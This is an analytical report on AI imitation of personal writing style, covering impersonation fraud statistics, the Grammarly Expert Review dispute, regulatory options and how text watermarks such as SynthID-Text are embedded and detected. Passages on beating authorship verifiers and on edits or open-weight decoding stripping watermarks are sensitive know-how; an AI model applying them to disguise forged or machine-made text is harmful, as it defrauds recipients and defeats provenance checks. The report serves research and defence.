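- The HTML, the hidden code that controls an email's layout, contained long explanatory comments.
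- The code had neatly labelled sections, some with headings in capitals or banners made of equals signs.
- The template was highly uniform. Invoice numbers and the storyline stayed largely the same from one target to the next, while the company details changed.
- The emails contained em dashes.

These signs are weak evidence of AI use. Human programmers also comment their code and label its sections, ordinary mail-merge software produces uniform emails, and many people use em dashes. Microsoft itself says that the signs do not establish how much of the content AI generated. Most of them are in the code, not the wording, so a recipient reading the email would not have seen them.

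Microsoft does not report that the attackers copied any executive's personal style, and its description makes this unlikely. A program that imitated each executive would have produced different wording for each one, but the attackers changed names and company details within a fixed story. The approval was also too short to show much personal style. Microsoft printed only a few samples, so other versions may have varied more.

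The forged thread contained the longest passages in the executive's voice. In it, the executive asked for the invoice to go straight to the recipient, with "no need to copy me", yet the invoice arrived in an email from the executive. A clerk could have noticed this contradiction without knowing how the executive usually wrote.

Microsoft does not say how many companies paid. At this scale, the fraud can make money even if few recipients believe the message. If one email in 100,000 had succeeded, the attackers would have received ten payments, worth nearly $500,000 in total.

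Other campaigns also targeted large numbers of people. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* quotes Microsoft's account of an automated campaign on 1 June 2026 that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. In one of its two lures, the attackers posed as sales executives and asked for an ageing report, a list of overdue customer invoices. Mimecast's *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads* describes a campaign before August 2026 that already used forged threads, with invented conversations between executives and outside suppliers.

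### Messages in the names of US officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to current or former officials and their contacts. The senders tried to build rapport and then gain access to the target's accounts, for example by sending a malicious link that supposedly led to another messaging service. They could then use a hijacked account to find the owner's contacts and approach them under a trusted name.

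The May notice dated the start of the campaign to April 2025. In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced the activity to at least 2023 and added White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress to the list of people impersonated. The targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances.

The first contact was usually a text message. The sender briefly discussed a subject the target knew well and almost immediately suggested moving to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. The conversation there might turn to trade policy, a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. Some senders then asked for a copy of a passport, a money transfer or an introduction to someone else. Others asked for an authentication code that would let them copy the target's contact list.

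The FBI's notices mention AI only in connection with the voice messages, so they are not evidence that a language model wrote the texts or copied any official's style. An impersonator could write the sample text in the December notice, which proposes a call on Signal and gives a number, without knowing anything about the official's habits. Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* interprets the campaign as an attempt to exploit the authority of well-known names.

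Style might have mattered more to the relatives and acquaintances, who knew how the official normally wrote. The notices contain no information on how often these people were deceived, or whether odd wording made any of them suspicious.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* reports that in November 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with stealing more than $129 million from companies around the world between 2024 and 2026. The men allegedly began by asking employees to help with a "confidential financial transaction", then used AI-generated voices and images of executives and lawyers to make the request convincing. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that police arrested the men in Europe and that they are awaiting extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

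### What the FBI's fraud figures count

The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). One category is business email compromise (BEC), in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a trusted contact to obtain an unauthorised transfer of money. The clerk's fake payment request would fall into this category. The figures below come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the averages and shares are calculated from its totals.

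| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average BEC loss | Losses from all reported online crime | BEC share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 | $12.5 billion | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 | $16.6 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | $20.9 billion | 15% |

Complaints of business email compromise (BEC) rose by 16 per cent in 2025, and losses rose by 10 per cent. Over the two years to 2025, BEC losses grew by 3 per cent, while losses from all reported online crime grew by 67 per cent.

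Only 135 of the BEC complaints in 2025, about one in 180, mentioned AI. They accounted for $30.3 million, or 1 per cent of BEC losses. Their average loss was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all BEC complaints, but with so few cases, a few very large thefts could explain the difference. People who lose a large sum may also investigate more thoroughly and so be more likely to suspect AI.

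The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it refers to AI, which does not reliably show whether the fraudster used it. A clerk who receives a well-phrased email cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and someone who wrongly suspects a chatbot may mention it in a complaint. In its discussion of investment scams, the FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The $129 million in the New York charges is more than four times the AI-related losses from business email compromise reported for 2025. The two figures cover different periods and places, but the comparison suggests that the FBI's count misses a great deal of AI-related fraud.

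These figures omit several distinctions that matter for persona steering. The AI-related cases include cloned voices as well as written messages. BEC includes messages from both hijacked accounts and lookalike addresses, and it covers phone numbers and video meetings as well as email. The FBI also does not record whether a message resembled the supposed sender's writing. If both victims mentioned AI, the statistics would therefore not distinguish a fraudster who trained a model on a manager's emails from one who asked a chatbot for a polite payment reminder.

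### The argument that cheap steering increases fraud

The case for expecting more fraud from persona steering rests on four premises:

1. Matching a person's style is now cheap.
2. Fraudsters can obtain samples of that person's writing.
3. Recipients rely on style when they decide whether a message is genuine.
4. The difficulty of matching style was what held fraudsters back.

A rough imitation of someone's writing usually costs almost nothing, since it needs only a prompt with a few sample emails. It is less clear that close imitations are cheap. Zeng and Nini's verifiers mostly rejected GPT-4o's attempts, and the literary imitations that impressed expert readers came from models trained on authors' complete works. But fraud may not require a close imitation.

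Writing samples are easier to find for some people than for others. Executives and officials publish speeches, articles and posts, but other people often write these for them, and their public prose may differ from a two-line email to a clerk. The most useful samples are in the person's mailbox. However, a fraudster who has broken into the mailbox has less need of them, because he can send messages from the real address, reply within real conversations and see which payments are due. Someone who has exchanged emails with a manager for years, such as a supplier or former employee, could imitate the manager without breaking into anything.

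Whether recipients rely on style depends on how well they know the sender. Starbuck copied his wife's semicolons, apparently because he expected her family and friends to notice how she wrote. A clerk in a large company may never have received an email from the chief executive, and would then have nothing to compare a forgery with. Freedom of the Press Foundation advises employees to consider whether it is unusual to hear from a senior leader at all, which is a better question for that clerk. The phishing trials did not isolate the effect of a familiar style.

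The fourth premise has the least support. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and found that most were low-effort, generic messages. Fraudsters would have little reason to send so many if generic messages never worked. But Microsoft counted attempts, and a few careful imitations could cause a large share of the losses.

If style had been the main obstacle, BEC would probably also have risen sharply once chatbots could imitate people. The FBI's figures show no such rise between 2023 and 2025. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that BEC activity largely returned to its historical level in the second quarter of 2026 after a brief surge. This is evidence that style was not the main obstacle, but it is not strong. Better email filters could have offset better forgeries, fraudsters may be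 slow to adopt new methods, and 2023 is a poor baseline because chatbots were already widely available.

A rival explanation is that these frauds succeed mainly through authority, urgency and control of a real account. An appeal to authority can succeed without imitating anyone's personal style. Complaints to the FBI about people impersonating government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million. Most of these victims had probably never corresponded with the official being impersonated. In July 2026 the FBI warned that fraudsters were posing as its staff to deceive people who had already lost money to a scam. Those people would know the agency's name but not how any particular agent writes.

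Timing and inside knowledge can also make a request believable. In August 2025, people about to complete a home purchase received an email in their lawyers' name and transferred more than $449,000. The bank still held the full amount when the FBI asked it to freeze the account. In March of that year, a buyer in Missouri received instructions, apparently from the company handling the sale, to send over $1.3 million. The buyers in both cases were expecting to make a large payment, so the request was no surprise. The FBI does not say how the fraudsters knew about the sales or whether they copied anyone's style.

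Urgency and secrecy discourage the recipient from checking. The "confidential" transaction in the New York charges gave employees a reason not to ask a colleague, and a deadline leaves little time to call the supposed sender. Many recorded frauds use these tactics, but the cases cannot show how much each tactic contributes, because fraudsters usually combine them and nobody has run the same fraud on real victims with and without each one.

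Style could also matter under the rival explanation. Suppose a fraudster has taken over the manager's mailbox and the clerk replies, "Is this the same supplier as last month?" The fraudster now has to answer in the manager's voice. The answer comes from the genuine account, so it will pass checks on the sending address, and an unfamiliar tone may be the only clue left. Persona steering would be most useful in a long exchange of this kind. Before language models, it took a skilled writer or someone who knew the manager well to keep up such an exchange.

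AI can also increase fraud without imitating anyone in particular. A fraudster with poor English can use a chatbot to write correct business prose, translate a script or insert each company's details into a template. The FBI notes that chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name. Such an email need not sound like that executive, and Microsoft's August campaign is an example only of official-sounding email. Evidence that AI helps fraudsters is therefore not enough to show that persona steering helps them.

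Some fraud is also moving from writing to voice calls, where fraudsters have less need to imitate someone's writing style. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft was detecting nearly ten times as many malicious voice calls per week on Teams, its workplace chat service, as in mid-2025.

The argument is therefore strongest when the target knows how the impersonated person writes and exchanges several messages with the impersonator. It is weak for a single request to a stranger, the kind of fraud that the public record mostly describes. Even there, cheap steering could raise the success rate a little, and fraudsters who send a million emails need only a small gain to profit.

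### Which imitations come to light

This record probably underrepresents good imitations. Starbuck kept up his deception for almost three years, and linguists know about it only because somebody eventually became suspicious. A killer who imitated a victim more skilfully might never have appeared in a study. The semicolon evidence comes from one forger's telling mistake, so it cannot establish how often forgers make such mistakes.

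Payment fraud is less likely to stay hidden than a fraudulent request for a document or a customer list, which may never be discovered, because the real supplier will eventually ask for its money. Suppose that fraudsters send a company 1,000 crude requests for information and 100 close imitations of its managers, and that staff recognise 90 per cent of the crude messages and 20 per cent of the imitations. The company will record 900 crude messages and 20 imitations, so close imitations will make up only 2 per cent of the record, although they were 9 per cent of the requests. An email provider can also spot a mass campaign more easily than a single message, because it sees the same template at thousands of companies.

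Commercial interests may instead lead firms to exaggerate the role of AI. Microsoft, Mimecast and KnowBe4 all sell products or training against email fraud, and Microsoft's post on the August campaign recommends several of its own products. These firms can also study messages that nobody else can, so their reports are hard to replace or check. Microsoft's post is more careful than most marketing because it states the limits of its evidence about AI.

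That caution can weaken when other outlets cover a report. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, opens by presenting the campaign as an example of fraudsters' increasing use of AI, though a single campaign cannot show a trend. Smalley repeats Microsoft's caveat but then quotes an employee of the security firm Swimlane, who says that AI is making established frauds "more sophisticated and scalable".

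Companies that have suffered such frauds could provide better evidence because they have both the fraudulent message and the executive's genuine emails. They could test whether the fraudulent message is closer to the executive's style than a generic chatbot email making the same request. Long exchanges would suit this test best. Neither the FBI nor Microsoft reports such a comparison.

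## Legitimate uses of a controlled voice, weighed against misuse

Many lawful uses require a close imitation of someone's writing, which few of the recorded frauds needed. A games company wants a character to sound the same in every scene, and someone who sends forty emails a day may want drafts that don't sound like a chatbot. Developers have built steering tools for these purposes but have seldom asked users whether they help.

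### What people gain

Invented characters raise the fewest objections, because no real person is wronged. *DeSRPA* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used activation steering to make a 4-billion-parameter model play film and television characters. Vectors in a middle layer set the character's personality, and a vector in a later layer set the phrasing. A speech program then read the lines aloud. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well the replies fit the character's personality across 72 characters. It gave 0.76 when both text and speech were steered and 0.72 when only the speech was. GPT-4o Audio, a commercial system, received 0.80.

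Six experts, but no players, also rated the system on ten characters from the game *Genshin Impact*. They gave it 8.7 out of 10 for fluency but 6.1 for consistency, less than they gave a model fine-tuned for role-play. Tang and colleagues blame the low consistency score on the characters' exaggerated cartoon voices, which their speech program could not match, so we can learn little about the written lines from these ratings.

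When people write with a chatbot, its default voice displaces their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested whether editing can bring a writer's voice back. They asked 81 people to produce texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each person wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from their notes.

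Editing moved the drafts toward the editor's unassisted writing by 0.55 standard deviations, as measured with LUAR. It moved them less toward the other participants' writing, so people were doing more than making the text generically human. But the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to machine text than to the editor's unassisted writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled that writing.

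The participants did not seem to notice, rating the edited drafts as just as true to their style as their unassisted texts. Of the 81, 58 said they would prefer to work this way when style matters. They may have overlooked the machine's habits, or LUAR may measure habits that writers don't care about. The comparison was also rough, since it used only two unassisted texts per person, which were on different tasks and could be as short as 150 characters. Baumler and colleagues did not ask any recipients. A spouse might notice what the writer missed, as the volunteer's friends did in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

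A draft that began closer to the writer's style would need less repair, and some writers have more to repair than others. Some participants changed American usage to British or added religious phrases to a eulogy. Khan and colleagues designed STYLEMC with such people in mind, such as someone who writes in a dialect and wants suggestions that keep it. In one example, its revisions took on features of British English from the target's samples. However, they relied on automatic measures because people find individual styles hard to tell apart, so no dialect writer judged the suggestions. Better style may also not persuade people who prefer to write alone. In Baumler and colleagues' study, these people cared more than the others about the drafts' lack of originality, but no more about style.

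How someone writes also depends on who will read it. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (Hong and Li, 2026) introduces TRACE, a system that drafts an author's replies to several regular contacts. It is unrelated to Weng and colleagues' classifier-guided method of the same name. Hong and Li's system lists the author's most common words and the words typical of one contact, and estimates how the author's tone toward that contact is changing. It then gives GPT-5.6-terra a prompt containing this information and up to three earlier exchanges.

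Hong and Li tested the system on 216 emails by eight Enron employees and measured the error on 20 features of style. The error was 0.096 for the model with no history, 0.051 when the prompt included only the earlier exchanges, and 0.043 for the full system, so most of the improvement came from adding a few old emails to the prompt. Replacing one contact's word list with another's raised the error by less than 1 per cent, which is little evidence that the list captured anything about the relationship. Hong and Li also used the same error measure to train the system when to revise its drafts and to score the results. They ran no user study, so it is unknown whether the drafts would save anyone work.

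People who have lost their speech and type with a switch or an eye tracker write slowly, so they could gain more than most from a program that finishes sentences in their own style. None of the steering studies described so far recruited such users. Baumler and colleagues' participants left much of the machine's style in place, even though most people can retype a phrase in seconds. Corrections take far longer for someone who selects letters by eye, so that person would probably leave more of the program's wording unchanged. The program would therefore need to match the person's style from the start, perhaps by using messages written before the illness.

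Steering can also move a text away from its author's style. A whistleblower, or someone hiding from a violent partner, may need to write in public without a former colleague or the partner recognising the style. Khan and colleagues report that STYLEMC can edit a document so that attribution programs fail to identify its author, while keeping its meaning. The technology is also better suited to this than to forgery, since the best attacks that Alperin and colleagues tested succeeded more often at hiding an author than at imitating one. But these results come from tests against software, and a colleague may still recognise a whistleblower by the facts in the text. If the program steers toward a real colleague's style, the employer may also blame that colleague, which a blend of many writers' styles would avoid.

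### A living writer's name on a machine's advice

In August 2025, Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by Superhuman, launched a feature named Expert Review. Subscribers who paid $12 a month could get comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers and scholars, including Stephen King and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. According to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the program displayed a notice that it was "applying ideas from" Angwin and put her name beside a passage with advice such as "Sharpen the opening". A click brought up a longer suggestion, presented as "inspired" by her.

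Angwin alleges that the company neither asked nor told her. Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page, stating that the references implied no affiliation or endorsement. After press reports in March 2026, the company offered to remove anyone who emailed. Defector's *Vindicated at Last in My Years-Long Loathing of Grammarly* objects that writers had no list to check, so they had to use the tool and wait to see whether their names appeared. It also objects that the offer did nothing for dead authors. The company then withdrew the feature, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

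Angwin's case rests mainly on the use of names. New York law requires written consent before a business uses a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade. California has a similar statute, and its courts also recognise a broader right against commercial use of a person's identity. As the complaint describes them, neither statute mentions writing style. If Grammarly had given the same advice without the names, Angwin's claim would have been much weaker, and a court might have had to decide whether a recognisable style counts as part of someone's identity.

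Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, has defended the feature as attribution, saying that people whose work is used should be credited, according to The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*. Crediting a borrowed idea is reasonable, but a name beside a comment suggests that the person wrote it or would agree with it. According to Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, one suggestion under Angwin's name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person, which she called a deception that could end a journalist's career.

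This harm came from a poor imitation. A better one would have given advice closer to Angwin's own and done less damage to her reputation. But it would also have been a better substitute for hiring her, which would have strengthened her other grievance.

Another of the named journalists, PC Gamer editor Wes Fenlon, later received an offer that included consent, which he describes in the magazine's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026). On 18 March GPTZero, the company behind one of the detectors that Epoch AI tested, offered him $2,000 to help create an AI reviewer by setting out some editing principles and checking sample outputs. He still found the product offensive, because the underlying model had learned from other writers' work without permission and because he thought the fee was far too low for helping to make his profession obsolete. Consent and a chance to check the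 output would have dealt with the false advice, but not with those objections.

### Four cases, one fact at a time

Four facts matter most in judging an imitation: whether the person imitated agreed to it, whether readers know they are reading an imitation, whether the target is a real person, and whether readers rely on who wrote the text. The table lists these facts for four cases.

| Case | Target agreed | Readers know | Real target | Readers rely on authorship |
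|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dead president in a classroom game | Impossible | Yes | Yes | No |
| A living novelist's style, sold without permission | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| An assistant writing as its owner | Yes | Often not | Yes | Depends on the message |
| A forged note from a relative | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A classroom game in which a program speaks as Abraham Lincoln is acceptable even though he can't consent, because the pupils know a program is speaking and nobody acts on its words as if they were his. But if the teacher hands out one of the program's letters as a document from an archive, the pupils will believe Lincoln wrote it, and the exercise will teach false history. The teacher could avoid that danger by using an invented president, but using a living one would raise the question of consent again.

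A living person's consent isn't always necessary, however. A California court dismissed claims against Netflix over a character who resembled the drag queen Vicky Vox and appeared for less than a minute in one episode. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* explains that the court treated the likeness as raw material for a larger work whose value did not come mainly from that likeness. The maker of a satirical game with a small part for a living president could make the same argument, but it would be harder to make for a product that people buy for the named voice.

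When a seller openly advertises imitations of a novelist, readers know what they are buying, and the novelist is the one with a complaint. A licence would settle most of it. Dropping the novelist's name from the advertising would weaken the legal claim, but the imitations would still compete with the novelist's books. That competition could be serious, since general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment mostly preferred the cheap fine-tuned imitations to human ones. If the seller instead presented the text as the novelist's lost manuscript, the buyers would be victims as well. A student who wrote the same pastiche for a class would not wrong the novelist or anyone else.

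The assistant has its owner's consent, so any complaint has to come from the reader. A supplier who receives "Friday works for us" wants to know whether the manager agreed to Friday, and doesn't need to know who chose the words. Someone who receives an apology may care a great deal, because part of its value is the effort of writing it. An examiner relies on authorship even more directly. Baumler and colleagues warn that not mentioning the machine's part makes it harder for readers to know whom they are dealing with. The owner's consent also has to cover the particular message. If the assistant agrees to Friday before the manager has read the draft, the supplier relies on a decision the manager has not made. If the office keeps the assistant running after the manager resigns, it no longer has the manager's consent.

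The forged note fails on every count, and changing one fact does not always make it acceptable. If the relative dictated the message to a carer who used a chatbot to tidy it, the relative has consented and the reader has a genuine message. A note openly labelled as a machine's imitation and read out at a birthday party might be in poor taste but would cheat nobody. But if the fraudster invents a cousin abroad instead of copying a real one, the reader still loses the money. Copying a real cousin wrongs that cousin as well.

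Consent protects the person being imitated and disclosure protects the reader, so neither can replace the other. A manager cannot consent for a supplier the manager deceives, and a label that informs Expert Review's customers does not give Angwin a say in how her name is used.

### Restricting the technique or restricting the conduct

People who want to restrict the technique can argue that fraud law comes too late. Prosecutors in New York allege that three men stole from companies for two years before their arrest, and many victims will never recover their money. Recipients can't protect themselves by reading more carefully, since even friends confuse people with their imitators. Restricting a tool that makes deception easy could protect people before they lose anything.

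But impersonation doesn't use a separate technique that could be restricted. Weng and colleagues used the same reweighting to make GPT-2 less toxic and to make it play Thor, with different weights for each. A ban on steering a model toward a person's style would also prohibit the email assistant, the speech aid and perhaps the whistleblower's disguise, while a fraudster could go back to writing a prompt. Most of the recorded frauds didn't depend on personal style, so the ban would also prevent less fraud than its supporters hope.

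Restricting only deceptive conduct avoids these problems. A law against posing as someone else for money applies whether fraudsters used a steered model or wrote the text themselves, and it does not restrict games or parody. Legislators do not need to revise it whenever a new steering method appears.

A rule against deception alone works only if somebody notices the deception. Expert Review was on sale for about seven months before journalists reported that it was using their names, even though it was part of a product whose maker claims 40 million daily users. Private forgeries are even harder to discover. The rule would also do nothing for a novelist whose style is imitated for buyers who know they are getting an imitation.

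Rules for businesses that sell the voices of named living people could fill part of this gap. They could require such a business to get consent first, publish the list of names and let each person review sample output. Regulators can find and inspect a product like this, and the rules would apply whether it used prompting, fine-tuning or classifier-guided decoding. Because protection now varies from state to state, the Authors Guild wants a federal right to sue over unauthorised digital replicas, and it wants that right to expressly cover authors' names.

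American courts have been somewhat willing to hear claims against a toolmaker as well as its users. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) describes how a federal appeals court let a reality-television contestant's claim proceed against the maker of Reface, an app for swapping faces with celebrities. The ruling did not settle who was right, and it concerned images, so it is only a loose guide to how courts would treat imitation of written style.

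On present evidence, laws against deception and consent rules for commercial voices seem better than limits on steering itself. Such limits might become the better choice if investigators found that close imitations of private people were causing large losses and that the forgers relied on a method with few other uses.

### What classifier guidance adds, and what a provider can limit

Classifier-guided decoding has not yet given forgers much that they couldn't get from prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting takes less skill, and fine-tuning produced the imitations that won over expert readers. Newton describes Grammarly's tools as little more than a ChatGPT prompt turned into a button, so even the Expert Review dispute probably involved no special steering method. None of the tests described so far shows TRACE imitating a private person better than a prompt does.

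Steering could matter more to someone trying to beat a known verifier. STYLEMC already steers by an authorship embedding, and an attacker with a copy of the defender's embedding could steer by that instead. But the attacker could also generate many drafts with an ordinary chatbot and keep the one that scores best, which takes more computing but less expertise.

A games company gains more from classifier guidance than a fraudster does, because it can add each new character in seconds once it has prepared the language model. Restricting only classifier guidance would therefore probably hurt legitimate developers more than fraudsters.

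The provider of a closed model can withhold token probabilities, as OpenAI does for some models, which blocks TRACE but does not affect prompting. It can ask a customer who wants to fine-tune a model on someone's emails to prove that they control the mailbox. It can also refuse to offer a named writer's voice without a licence, and suspend an account that generates payment requests in the names of hundreds of executives.

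These measures work poorly against a single careful fraudster. A manager who wants help with a reply and a thief who has stolen the manager's emails can submit the same samples with the same request. A thief who has taken over the mailbox can also prove control of it. A filter for famous names would not flag the manager's name, but it might well block a student's parody of Stephen King.

Someone who runs an open-weight model faces none of these checks. The model's licence may forbid impersonation, but the developer can't see how people use their copies and can't withdraw them after download. The user can read the token probabilities and train the model on any text.

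Some people with the best reasons to steer a model also have good reasons to run it themselves. Khan and colleagues mention private, personalised writing on the user's own device as a use for smaller models. Hong and Li's system sends private correspondence to OpenAI, and they acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee of privacy. They cite Panza, a personalised writing project that runs entirely on local machines. A person hiding from a violent partner may not want any company to hold both their original and disguised text. Requiring all persona steering to go through a provider would make misuse easier to spot, but these users would have to hand over the writing they most need to protect.

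## Watermarks, signatures and other provenance tools

The company behind a chatbot often can't tell a manager from a thief who has stolen the manager's emails, but it can put the same hidden mark in the text it generates for both. Such a mark is one kind of provenance tool. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts these tools by technique, such as watermarking, metadata and logging. For the clerk, it is more useful to sort them by what they can reveal:

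- **Which model produced a text.** A watermark can show this, and so can a log in which a provider keeps a record of its output.
- **Who sent it.** Email authentication checks the sending domain, a personal digital signature checks the sender's key, and a phone call checks with the sender directly.
- **What happened to it on the way.** A signed record attached to a file can list how someone made and edited it, and can show whether anyone has tampered with it since.

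### Favoured words and the z-score

The simplest text watermark makes some tokens slightly more likely than others. Before each token, the program combines a secret key with the preceding word or words and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two random-looking halves. It adds a fixed amount to the logits of one half, which many researchers call the "green list", and then draws a token as usual. The split changes with the preceding words, so readers see no consistent preference. For example, "invoice" may be in the favoured half after "the" but not after "your".

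Classifier-guided decoding changes token probabilities at the same step as a watermark, but uses a classifier instead of a key. If the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 0.5, adding 0.62 to their logits raises it to 0.65. The effect is much smaller when one token is already very likely. An unfavoured token with a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.98.

To test a text, the holder of the key recreates the split at each position and counts how many tokens fall in the favoured half. Someone writing without the key would land there about half the time. If G of T tokens are favoured, the test statistic is

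z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

In a text of 200 tokens, chance would put about 100 in the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the count is 130, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 75,000 would reach that count. The table shows how the same 65 per cent share becomes stronger evidence as the text gets longer.

| Tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Unmarked texts with at least this count |
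|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

Forty tokens is about thirty words, enough for a brief payment request. With a threshold of 26, the test would wrongly flag about 400 of 10,000 human-written emails of that length. These figures also assume that each token is independent evidence. A repeated phrase produces the same split each time, so a well-designed detector counts it only once.

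A chatbot that only proofreads a text adds very little watermark to detect. Suppose it changes 10 tokens in the manager's 200-token email, and all 10 are favoured. About 95 of the other 190 will be favoured by chance, giving a total of 105 and a z-score of only 0.7. About a quarter of unmarked texts would score at least as high.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published a different method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes how the program makes the random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

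SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Suppose the text so far is "Please pay the invoice", and the model gives "today" a probability of 0.5, "before" 0.3 and "by" 0.2. The program draws four candidates according to these probabilities and gets "today", "by", "before" and "today" again. The key and the preceding words assign every token a 0 or a 1 for each round. In the first round, "today" has a 0 while "by" and "before" have a 1, so "by" and "before" each beat a "today". In the second round, "before" has a 1 and "by" has a 0, so the program writes "before". When two candidates tie, it picks one at random.

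The detector uses the key to recover these values for every word in a text. Words written without the key average about half ones and half zeros, and words that won tournaments have more ones than that. The real system uses many more rounds and calculates the outcome directly from the probabilities, because drawing all the candidates would take too long.

Each token is as likely to get a 1 as a 0, so the tournament favours no word across many contexts. This kind of watermark should therefore leave a character's voice, and the rates of function words that stylometry measures, almost unchanged. But when all four candidates are the same word, the tournament cannot affect the output. This often happens when the model copies a name or an account number, so the most important part of a payment request carries almost no watermark.

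The published tests checked whether watermarking lowers the quality of text. Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are coarse and could miss a small change in tone, but human raters in a controlled side-by-side comparison also saw no difference in quality.

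Imitating a person's style should not weaken the watermark much. In Epoch AI's test, AI-text detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of imitations because they rely on how a text reads, whereas a watermark detector checks the words against the key, regardless of style. But a chatbot that copies whole phrases from the manager's old emails has fewer words left to choose, which makes the watermark weaker.

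Human edits can greatly reduce a watermark's reliability, a point Geng and Poibeau cite from the SynthID-Text study. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI also found in tests of its own system that editing can weaken the watermark.

### The marking rules and who can check a mark

Text watermarks became common in 2026 largely because of European law. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. Systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

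Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version requires providers to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but exempts shorter text. A two-sentence payment request therefore need not be watermarked, and it would be too short to test reliably anyway.

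Google already used SynthID on most of its AI-generated text before the law took effect, according to Information Age. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarking for all of the company's current models and several older ones.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In October it began phasing in its own system, textGrain, for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Developers elsewhere can opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

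The clerk would struggle to use any of these marks. Only the provider can test for its own mark, because the test needs the secret key, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. That excludes an accounts department checking a suspicious email. OpenAI is also giving researchers access first. By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the code must make their detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each one in turn.

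Anthropic says a mark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and that the mark contains nothing about the user. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since the text may be short, heavily edited or the work of another company's model. Logs could be more useful after a fraud, because a provider that stores its output can search it for a matching message. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ reports that the code treats logging as an optional extra, better suited to text than to images. But a searchable store of users' drafts would be a serious privacy risk, especially for people who use a chatbot to disguise their writing.

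California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. It took effect on the same day as the EU duty, after a delay from January 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg presents Claude's text watermark as a response to new rules in both Europe and California, but Anthropic attributes it only to the EU law.

### Open-weight models and marks in the weights

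Most watermarks, including SynthID-Text, work during decoding, when a program turns the model's probabilities into words. The provider runs that program on a closed service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model runs their own and can leave out the watermark. TRACE and similar methods need the model's token probabilities, so the people best placed to use them mostly control the decoding themselves.

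A developer could instead train the watermark into the model's weights, the internal numbers that anyone who downloads the model receives. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate the output of another model that used a decoding watermark. The trained model then produced text with a detectable watermark under ordinary decoding, so the user didn't have to run any special program.

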